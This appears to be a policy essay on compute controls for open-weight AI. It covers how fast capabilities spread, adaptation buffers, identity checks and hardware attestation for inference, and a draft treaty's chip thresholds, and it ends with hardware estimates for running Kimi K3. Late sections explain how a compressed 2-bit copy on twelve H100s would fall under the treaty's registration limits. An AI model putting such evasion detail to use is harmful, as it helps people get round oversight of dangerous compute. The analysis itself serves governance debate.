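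This reply works better for very large deployments than for moderately large ones. At the rate in the AgentPerf test, an army that wanted 100,000 agents would need about 1,740 GB300 chips, or 25 racks. NVIDIA had sold about 21,000 such racks by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A determined state could probably smuggle in 25, or use a larger number of weaker chips from its own industry. For 100 million agents, it would need more than 1.7 million GB300 chips, which is more than had been sold worldwide by then. A government can take chips from its own companies to cover some of the shortfall, but then firms like Moonshot have fewer to serve customers and train new models.

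## The view that controls buy time to prepare

An army that can run 100,000 AI agents this year may be able to run many more in a few years, and training a model of a given quality is also getting cheaper. Some researchers therefore accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and value compute controls for slowing the spread. Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes want to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. How long the delay lasts depends on how fast AI gets cheaper and on whether somebody publishes the weights first.

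### Why the biggest spenders get there first

The reasoning comes from a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023). It connects the money that a developer spends on training to the performance of the finished AI model, in two steps:

- b = f_h(i)
- p = f_a(b), and therefore p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is performance, for instance how well the model predicts text outside its training data. f_h depends on the price of hardware, and f_a depends on how efficient the training methods are. A capability, such as finding flaws in software, appears once performance passes a certain level.

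Both functions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Suppose a level of performance costs $100 million to reach this year. Next year a developer can reach the same level for less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who keeps spending $100 million gets a better model every year, which they call the performance effect.

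The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

If everyone benefits equally from these improvements, the developer with the largest budget still gets the most performance at any given moment, and so is the first to reach the level a dangerous capability requires. By the time smaller developers reach it, the leader may have found an even more dangerous capability. Some specialized biology models are exceptions, because they could be dangerous but need little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year. Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read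 handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps there.

### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Suppose the leader spends R times as much as a smaller developer, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year. The smaller developer matches today's leader after t years, when g^t = R. This gives:

- t = log R / log g

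A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would wait about 6.3 years to afford the same capability if costs fell threefold a year. Costs are probably falling faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year. Together, these rates cut costs about 15-fold a year, which shortens the wait to 2.6 years.

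Ho's 80 percent interval for the fall in compute runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the wait could be as long as 6.3 years or as short as 1.6. Other estimates vary just as widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the least compute any model had used so far to reach each level of ability, and found that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median fall of about tenfold a year, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold, and called its own method "quite unreliable". Few developers disclose how much compute they used, so all these estimates rest on a small number of models.

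Small developers may also wait longer than the formula implies. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, though the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and that some improvements help more in large training runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger scales, leaders gain more from the same discovery than small developers do.

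The leaders' budgets are growing too, with the cost of training frontier models rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a smaller developer's budget stays flat while the cost of reaching a given capability falls 15-fold a year, each year of that growth adds about five and a half months to its wait for the newest capabilities.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long compute controls can delay a developer. Suppose they leave it with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, and better software has to make up the difference. This takes one year at Ho's best guess, with a range of seven months to 3.3 years. The developer would reach every new capability that much later for as long as the controls kept it at a tenth, but it would still get there. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if training kept getting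 cheaper, for example once a single consumer chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### What publication does to the wait

For simplicity, these calculations assume that everyone has to train their own model. Pilz and colleagues then drop this assumption, because a leading developer can publish its weights. The developer that would have waited 2.6 years then gets the capability on the day of release, provided it has the hardware to run the model.

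Pilz and colleagues call publishing a model's parameters "immediate, irreversible diffusion". They acknowledge that publication lets independent researchers examine the model, but would prefer that developers share the parameters only with researchers they consider responsible. They also want governments to build defenses during what they call the critical period, between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors.

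Publishing model weights shortens the delay that chip controls create. If controls delay a hostile group's own training run by three years but somebody publishes an equally good model after six months, the group waits only six months. The delay then depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Chip controls can lengthen that lag only by slowing down the developers who publish.

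### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should concentrate on preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread. She wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Those three want to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

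Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, which need enormous clusters that governments can find fairly easily. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and the compute needed for it keeps shrinking. Preventing terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability target. Toner compares this to a world where a small nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. On this view, chip export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

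Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this time society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Delaying wide access to a capability lengthens the buffer, and Toner supports the practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities also lengthen it, because preparation can start before any model has the capability. In early 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

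Toner may disagree with supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems. She finds that many of them, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start. She acknowledges that her own approach could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has little experience of adapting to machines that escape human control.

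### Preparing for a capability that everyone will have

Toner offers her list of preparations only as a sketch. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) provide a more systematic way to draw one up. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

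They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Chip controls and decisions about publishing weights act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital, it might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Purpose | Examples |
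|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the attack harder or riskier to attempt | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defense | Make the attempt fail | Finding and fixing software flaws, sharing information about attacks |
| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

Society has to assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out, measure whether they work, and repeat the process as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They warn that people may know what to do and still not do it, because institutions are weak or governments fail to coordinate. For example, decades passed between the discovery that smoking kills and serious measures against it.

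Some of these measures, such as backup generators that keep hospitals running during an attack on the grid, don't require a better model than the attacker's. But finding software flaws before attackers do requires early access to a strong model, so a delay is most obviously useful there. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives key companies a head start in using its Mythos model to secure their systems. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21* carries an estimate that releasing Mythos with open weights in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can check this figure, but it suggests how much some people think the delay was worth.

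After finding a flaw, defenders also have to get the repaired software onto people's computers quickly, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed one click from the victim. Shipping fixes quickly is much easier for a browser that updates itself than for old equipment in a hospital.

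### Whether there is enough time

The open-weight lag may be too short for much of this preparation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that publicly available AI is "at most a few months" behind the frontier. They don't object strongly to chip export controls, but consider them a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible. If restrictions can delay access by only a few months, they say, the urgent task is to invest in resilience. They also think relying mainly on restrictions is brittle, since one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions when nobody has prepared anything else.

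Their estimate counts paid access to closed models as well as open weights. A company can monitor its customers and cut them off, so the gap that matters for serious misuse may be somewhat longer. Even so, a few months might be enough to repair widely used software whose makers can send out updates, but not to replace a power grid's control systems or build vaccine factories. As Toner suggests, those projects have to start from a forecast, before a frontier model first shows the capability.

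Events in October 2026 suggest that even the software work takes longer than a few months. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", that put emergency responders in software security under strain. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but expects the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

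Governments may also waste the time they get. After the American government imposed and then lifted its restrictions on Mythos in June 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the administration had a window to hire technical staff, build resilience and standardize how it evaluates open-source models. It could easily miss that window. One reason, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, is that building resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not very good at, whereas the executive branch can restrict a company by itself. A government that has just imposed a restriction may also feel less pressure to build resilience, in which case the delay achieves little.

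In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Slowing down would delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability, which helps anyone already preparing for it, but it would not necessarily lengthen the gap between first appearance and wide availability. That gap would shrink if smaller developers carried on at full speed while the leaders slowed down. Pilz and colleagues raise this possibility about developers who put safety first.

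### Using stronger models for defense

A common reply to worries about a short lag is that leaders will have better models by the time a dangerous capability has spread. They can use these models to find flaws that attackers could exploit with weaker models, or to detect attacks in progress. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may keep an advantage even where performance can't improve further, because they have the chips to run many more copies of a model. Chip controls can help preserve that advantage even after model weights are public.

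The security researcher Joshua Saxe is optimistic that AI will favor defense. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more AI chips, and can check their software before releasing it. He argues that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organization, so AI may offer more to defenders. There is some precedent for this. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automatic tools have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, and that these tools became mainly defensive even though anyone could download them. But in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline.

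Saxe uses this argument against restrictions. He wants companies to make the cyber capabilities of their closed frontier models widely available while monitoring for abuse, and he wants American laboratories to release more open-weight models. Part of his case is hard to dismiss, because schools, small businesses and local governments get little direct benefit from the strongest model if only a few large companies may use it during the delay. They also lack the spare chips that in theory give defenders their advantage. Toner is more cautious about defensive AI. She thinks using frontier models against weaker ones can work to some extent in some cases, and should be one part of preparing during the buffer.

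Biology is the hardest case. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They therefore suggest controlling what an attacker needs besides AI, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. Anthropic has proposed similar measures, including early warning systems, protective equipment and hardened buildings, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most of these take years to put in place, but they also work against attackers who don't use AI, so governments can justify them before a dangerous model exists.

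Pilz and colleagues concede that defenses and oversight of compute may both be inadequate if AI lets individuals do enormous harm. For capabilities that are inherently hard to defend against, Heim and Pilz want governments to develop ways to substantially delay their spread, including tighter control over compute, before those measures are needed. Such controls would have to take effect before anyone published a model with the capability.

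## The view that controls can be extended to running models

Published weights can't be used until someone loads them onto chips, so some researchers and lawyers think governments can still regulate models after publication. Today's rules mostly apply when a company sells chips abroad or trains a model, but governments could add rules for running one.

Existing law largely does not cover inference, the running of trained models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the 2023 American executive order on AI and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI. All three tie their duties to the compute used in training, and none sets duties for inference.

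Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. His opening example, the June 2026 order against Anthropic, relied on a chokepoint that disappears once a model's weights are public, because no single company then handles every request to the model. Other proposals focus on the companies that rent out computing power, the chips, the owners of large clusters, and the websites that distribute weights.

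### Identity checks by cloud providers

Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, want companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI to have the same duty as banks to know who their customers are. A provider would verify customers' identities, keep records, and cut off anyone the law forbids it to serve. For people who run a public model on rented chips, this would restore some of the supervision that ended when the developer published the weights.

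Much of the technology needed to extend controls to running models already exists. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all tie requests to their services to an authenticated account. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. These measures fall short of the checks that banks carry out. The United States proposed reporting rules for cloud services under the 2023 executive order, but they never took effect, and the government later revoked the order.

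An identity check could cover someone who rents one chip for an hour, but governments would probably set a minimum, as Kembery suggests for online marketplaces in spare computing power. Few companies rent chips for training, and those that do are large and commit to long jobs, while inference involves an enormous number of small requests, many sent by software. Knowing who a customer is also reveals little about what they are doing, since harmful work can look much like ordinary work. The checks would therefore help most with very large customers, people already under sanctions, and investigations after something has gone wrong.

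Identity rules would not cover anyone who owns the hardware, or customers of providers in countries that don't take part. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give their models away to sell services around them. American identity rules would not directly bind those services, and might send them more customers.

### Chips that report on themselves

A chip that reports its location would show whether it is still in the country named in its export license, mainly to catch smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Location reporting can apply to a single chip, but it does not show what the chip is doing or who is using it remotely. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot used controlled servers through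 Thailand, those chips could have reported their location accurately the whole time.

Attestation would reveal more, because a protected part of the chip produces a signed record of what the chip is running, and an outsider can check the signature. Vinicius Santana Gomes, the adviser to Brazil's Federal District who wrote *The Open-Weight Paradox*, bases much of his case on a proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It would put a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. For instance, the second processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the model or the data. The chip's owner or a group of states acting jointly could set the rules.

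Gomes thinks that restricting the weights themselves mostly pushes people toward foreign providers and unmonitored machines, where governments see less. If the safeguards were in the hardware, the weights could circulate. He proposes three rules to begin with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only as registered instances, to prevent unauthorized copies.
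- Chips would check in with an authority at regular intervals, and would lose some of their capability if they missed a deadline.

Only the second rule is mainly about running models, and it suits closed models better than public ones, because people have already copied public weights to hardware outside the scheme. Another of his measures matters more for public models. He suggests that chips limit the computing they do for any workload without an attestation, to hinder the removal of safeguards and prevent large-scale misuse. Such a cap could work on a single chip, but it would presumably also slow down legitimate users whose software lacked the right certificate.

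Some computers, including many military ones, never connect to the internet. For these, Gomes suggests that the chip store a license and check it locally, with the owner renewing it from time to time. The authority could no longer intervene immediately, but it would still have some control over offline use.

Most current systems of this kind protect work on a computer's main processor, which runs models much more slowly than an AI chip. In one comparison using DeepSeek models, the AI chip was on average 12 times as fast. The available technology is therefore practical for small and distilled models, but governments worry most about large models.

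### Duties on platforms that host weights

By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. A law could require such a site to record where each model came from, refuse models that have not passed safety tests, or take down versions whose safeguards someone has removed. This could affect even one person downloading a model to one computer, but not copies that people already have. The law would therefore have the most effect when a model is released, and afterwards would mainly make the model harder for casual users to find.

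Gomes also wants to make companies pay for the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a business can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not at fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it covers open-weight models that a company distributes as part of a commercial offering. Gomes argues that this liability would give distributors, hosts and companies that sell fine-tuning a financial reason to check a model's safeguards. A volunteer who uploads a modified model for free would not have that incentive.

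The First Amendment may limit what the American government can require. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections either way. An article in Just Security raises a practical objection: export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

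An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should not be exempt from safety rules. It proposes requiring developers to reduce the foreseeable risks of their models to an acceptable level. Developers would have to do most of this work before publishing a model, and the people who download it would have no obligations under the rule.

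### How ready these measures are

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict use. Fifteen received the best rating, "currently deployable". The table shows some of those most relevant to public models.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated accounts and request tracing | Show who sent a request | Deployable now |
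| Limits on the region where a model runs | Keep use inside chosen jurisdictions | Deployable now |
| Attestation from protected hardware | Confirm which model and code ran | Near term, about 2 to 3 years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Tie the output to a particular model and input | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |
| Monitoring of power use per request | Use energy as a sign of activity | Speculative |

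These ratings are more favorable than the prospects for controlling public models. "Deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, which is far short of a working regulation. For example, providers can record the region that handled a request, but this does not prove which physical chip processed it. Ansari also based the ratings on large commercial services, and counts models that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage.

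The results were much worse when Ansari considered people who would not cooperate. The test combined three levels of capability with four roles: developers, companies that deploy a model, end users, and people who fine-tune one. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Account identity was adequate in two of the twelve combinations, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two, and irrelevant in the other six. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, but limits a platform imposes from outside may survive.

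The ratings seem reasonably careful. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

### Would a low chip threshold cover a public model?

One way to reach people who own their chips is to require the chips to be registered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspectors.

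The first version counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit of 1,280 GB on the chips' total memory. This limit was meant to make secret training across many small sites harder, but it also matters a good deal for people who run models.

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 GB, so a site that held the whole model in its chips' memory would exceed the limit and have to register, even if it had less computing power than 16 H100s. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in the AgentPerf test, ran on a server that would not have to register. The server had eight H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory and about the same computing power as an H100, for a total of 1,128 GB and about eight H100-equivalents.

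At the rate in that test, the server could run 11 agents, while a GB300 rack could run 4,140 and would clearly have to register. The threshold thus separates modest use of a large public model from heavy use fairly well, at least on H200 chips. It does so less well with newer chips. Four GB300 chips, with 288 GB each, would fit under the memory limit and could run about 230 agents if they were as efficient as in a full rack, which they probably would not be. The draft lets a technical body propose changes to the threshold, and suggests it might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

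Enforcing even the present line would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They propose combining sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

After registering, the owner of a covered site could still run Kimi K3, because the treaty allows declared facilities to keep using existing models. Inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were training something new. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping people from using weights that are already public isn't feasible. They aim instead to prevent large modifications, by prohibiting anyone from using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. They write that if a model could cause a catastrophe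 simply by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They want the halt to begin before anyone trains such a model.

Anthony Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) covers running models more directly. Hardware would report the amount of AI computation to national authorities and an international agency, and participating countries could set standards for training and running AI above a certain amount of computation. The agency could lower the legal limit as algorithms improved. This would be useful if heavy use made a public model dangerous, but the authorities would have to monitor everyday AI use as well as a few big training runs.

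### Privacy and the cost to ordinary users

Monitoring inference is more intrusive than monitoring training, because records of individual requests can reveal what people ask about their health, work or politics, while a record of a training run concerns a company's project. Ansari notes that the law on this kind of monitoring is less developed than the technology.

Attestation could collect less data, because a chip can confirm that it followed a rule without handing over the underlying data. But the same hardware could let a government slow down or switch off computers. Gomes takes seriously the risk that governments would use this power against critics, researchers or competitors of favored companies. Even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could disable.

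He would require several parties to approve any such action, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to activate them. He would also require tamper-evident logs open to independent audit, expiry dates for the rules, and formal seats for civil society groups in the oversight body. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on governments agreeing to share the power they hold.

One badly targeted control has already cut off ordinary users. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that the June 2026 order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, and argues that this helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep the models available to most Americans, but they would also have made it easier for the government to exclude everyone else.

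The burden would be heaviest in countries with little computing power. Gomes cites a count that found only 39 countries with public cloud regions, and only 30 of those had the chips that AI needs. For many of the others, downloading a small model is one of the few ways to use AI without sending their data abroad. He proposes development funding for chips with built-in safeguards, and regional bodies, perhaps under the African Union or Mercosur, to carry out verification. Otherwise these countries would have to use a verification system they had no part in running.

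### Chips already sold and models on laptops

New rules for chip design do little about the chips that people already own. Gomes accepts this, and compares the transition to the phasing out of leaded gasoline, when governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated the old for some years. The share of old chips could shrink quickly. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Li estimated, and every new chip has the safeguards from now on, chips without them would make up about 38 percent of capacity after one year and 6 percent after three. These assumptions are optimistic, since no chips with the safeguards are in mass production.

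Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The right measure depends on the harm. An army that needs millions of agents to keep up with its rivals would gain less and less from a fixed stock of old chips, but someone who needs one good server to attack a single problem would be no worse off after three years. The treaty would therefore register existing chips too. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could add monitoring equipment to old chips within one or two years, once governments have located the chips and the technology exists.

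Small models are even harder to control because they can run on an ordinary laptop, which is far below the treaty's limit on computing power. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit corresponds to between 48 and 160 of those PCs. Developers increasingly release models for consumer machines. Gomes notes that Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with official instructions and compressed versions for running the models locally.

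Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research into better algorithms, so that small models don't become dangerous. This is a severe measure, and it can't undo what researchers have already published. Gomes argues more modestly that hardware safeguards are worthwhile if they make evasion substantially more expensive, even if they don't cover everyone. That is a reasonable standard for a group that needs a rack of new chips, but someone whose model runs on a laptop they already own would face no extra cost.

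## How much hardware it takes to run a public model

Some public models run on a laptop and others need a rack of data-center chips, mainly because their memory requirements differ. A chip has to read the model's weights to produce a token, so the owner needs enough fast memory to hold them. Without enough memory, a model may not load at all, while low arithmetic speed only makes it run slowly.

### Why memory decides

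The space that the weights take up depends on how many there are and how precisely each one is stored:

- Weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training. That is too much for even the largest gaming cards, which have 32 GB. At 4 bits it takes up 13.5 GB and fits easily. Reducing precision this way is called quantization, and a careful 4-bit version usually loses little quality.

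Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in small networks called experts. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. K3 therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters, but 27 times the memory.

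In theory, one chip at the 4,800 export limit has enough arithmetic speed for more than 1,400 K3 tokens a second. That is plenty for one person, but the model would not fit in the chip's memory.

Memory also limits speed. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts the model, explains that arithmetic limits how fast a system reads a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. Based on the component sizes that AMD (2026) gives for K3, roughly 140 GB of weights must be read for each new token. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips can read 64,000 GB a second, so they could write at most about 460 tokens a second for a single user. Their peak arithmetic speed would be enough for well over 100,000 tokens a second.

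### What Kimi K3 needs

At 4 bits per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes (TB) of memory. Holding it takes 18 chips with 80 GB each or 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each, not counting working memory. The files Moonshot released on July 27, 2026 are larger, at 1.56 TB, because it stored the experts at about 4 bits per parameter and most of the rest at 16.

Working memory holds what the model keeps track of from the text so far. K3 needs fairly little for a model its size, because in 69 of its 93 layers this memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. AMD estimates that a million-token text adds about 15.5 GB of memory use on each of eight chips.

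Running a model in practice takes more chips than the division gives. The table compares the fewest chips that can hold the weights alone with the smallest set-ups that hosting companies and software developers describe for the full-precision model.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Minimum for 1.4 TB | Minimum for 1.56 TB | Smallest working set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 5 | 6 | 8 |
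| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 20 | 32 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 44 | 49 | No standard set-up |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide to running K3 on the free model-serving program vLLM, gives the figures for the B300, MI355X and B200. The cloud company Spheron points out that eight B200s hold 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little.

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains why 20 H100s are not enough. The usual method cuts every layer into equal pieces, one per chip. The number of pieces has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168 evenly. The largest number that does is 32, and the next smaller option, 16, would put more on each chip than it can hold. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four rented machines joined by ordinary Ethernet, and the model was answering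 requests eleven minutes after launch.

The same rule is a problem for anyone with many gaming cards, because even 32 pieces would be about 49 GB each, too big for a 32 GB card. Other software can assign whole layers to different cards, but then mostly only one card works at a time and the model runs more slowly.

Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, at a "spot" price, which is lower because the provider can take the machines back at any time. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, *System requirements?*, 35 H100s cost $875,000 to $1.4 million, so buying 32 would cost $800,000 to $1.28 million before the servers and network. At the low end of that range, buying would become cheaper than renting after about 17 months of running K3 around the clock. Forty-nine RTX 5090s would cost about $120,000 at the August 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, and probably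 more now that memory has become expensive.

These are the smallest systems that work, but not the most economical. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, and NVIDIA publishes setups with 32 H200s or 16 GB300s.

### Smaller copies and slower memory

Volunteers and small companies have compressed K3 well below 4 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers a 2-bit copy of 861 GB and a 1-bit copy of 594 GB. The 2-bit copy's first choice for the next token matches the original's about 90 percent of the time, and the 1-bit copy's about 79 percent. (The names are approximate, since some parts keep more bits.)

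Twelve H100s, with 960 GB of memory in total, could hold the 2-bit copy. That hardware would be under both limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which are 16 H100s' worth of computing power and 1,280 GB of memory. An owner could therefore avoid registration by accepting a somewhat worse model.

Compression can't go much further with current methods. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page where one volunteer publishes compressed copies of the model, storing little more than the sign of each weight shrank the files to about 500 GB but made the model useless. Removing experts worked better. In one layer, the most-used expert handled over 1,100 times as many tokens as the least-used, so the volunteer deleted 64 of the 896 experts in each layer. The resulting copy fits in a machine with 512 GB of memory and predicts text about as well as the volunteer's 1-bit copy with every expert.

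But predicting ordinary text is an easy test. A long programming or hacking task involves many thousands of tokens, so a small loss of accuracy on each could greatly reduce the number of tasks the model finishes.

The other way to save money is to keep the experts in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper per gigabyte than the memory on an AI chip but much slower. The table shows how long a single copy of K3 would take to write 10 million tokens, one after another, at the speeds that vLLM, Unsloth and the volunteer measured.

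| Hardware | Version of K3 | Tokens per second | Time for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300 chips, with a helper model | Full | 370 | 7.5 hours |
| 16 GB300 chips | Full | 118 | 24 hours |
| 4 B200 chips | 1-bit | 36 | 3 days |
| 8 H100 chips, experts in ordinary memory | 1-bit (Unsloth) | 11.5 | 10 days |
| 8 H100 chips, experts in ordinary memory | 1-bit (volunteer) | 6.8 | 17 days |

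The helper model in the first row predicts the next several tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the weights less often. The B200 result comes from Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*.

Slow memory is a bigger handicap for agents, which read much more than they write. The volunteer's system read prompts at only 3 tokens a second. At that rate, a 27,000-token request, the average in the AgentPerf test, would take two and a half hours just to read.

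People disagree about how cheaply someone could build such a machine. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3, one user proposed running the full model on used servers for about $6,000 to $9,000, at 3 to 6 tokens a second, but had not built the system. Others replied that the memory alone would cost far more, and one estimated that 1.5 TB of a newer type would cost about $50,000. The plan also called for holding the parts of K3 outside the experts on two graphics cards with a total of 64 GB of memory, but those parts take up about 114 GB at full precision.

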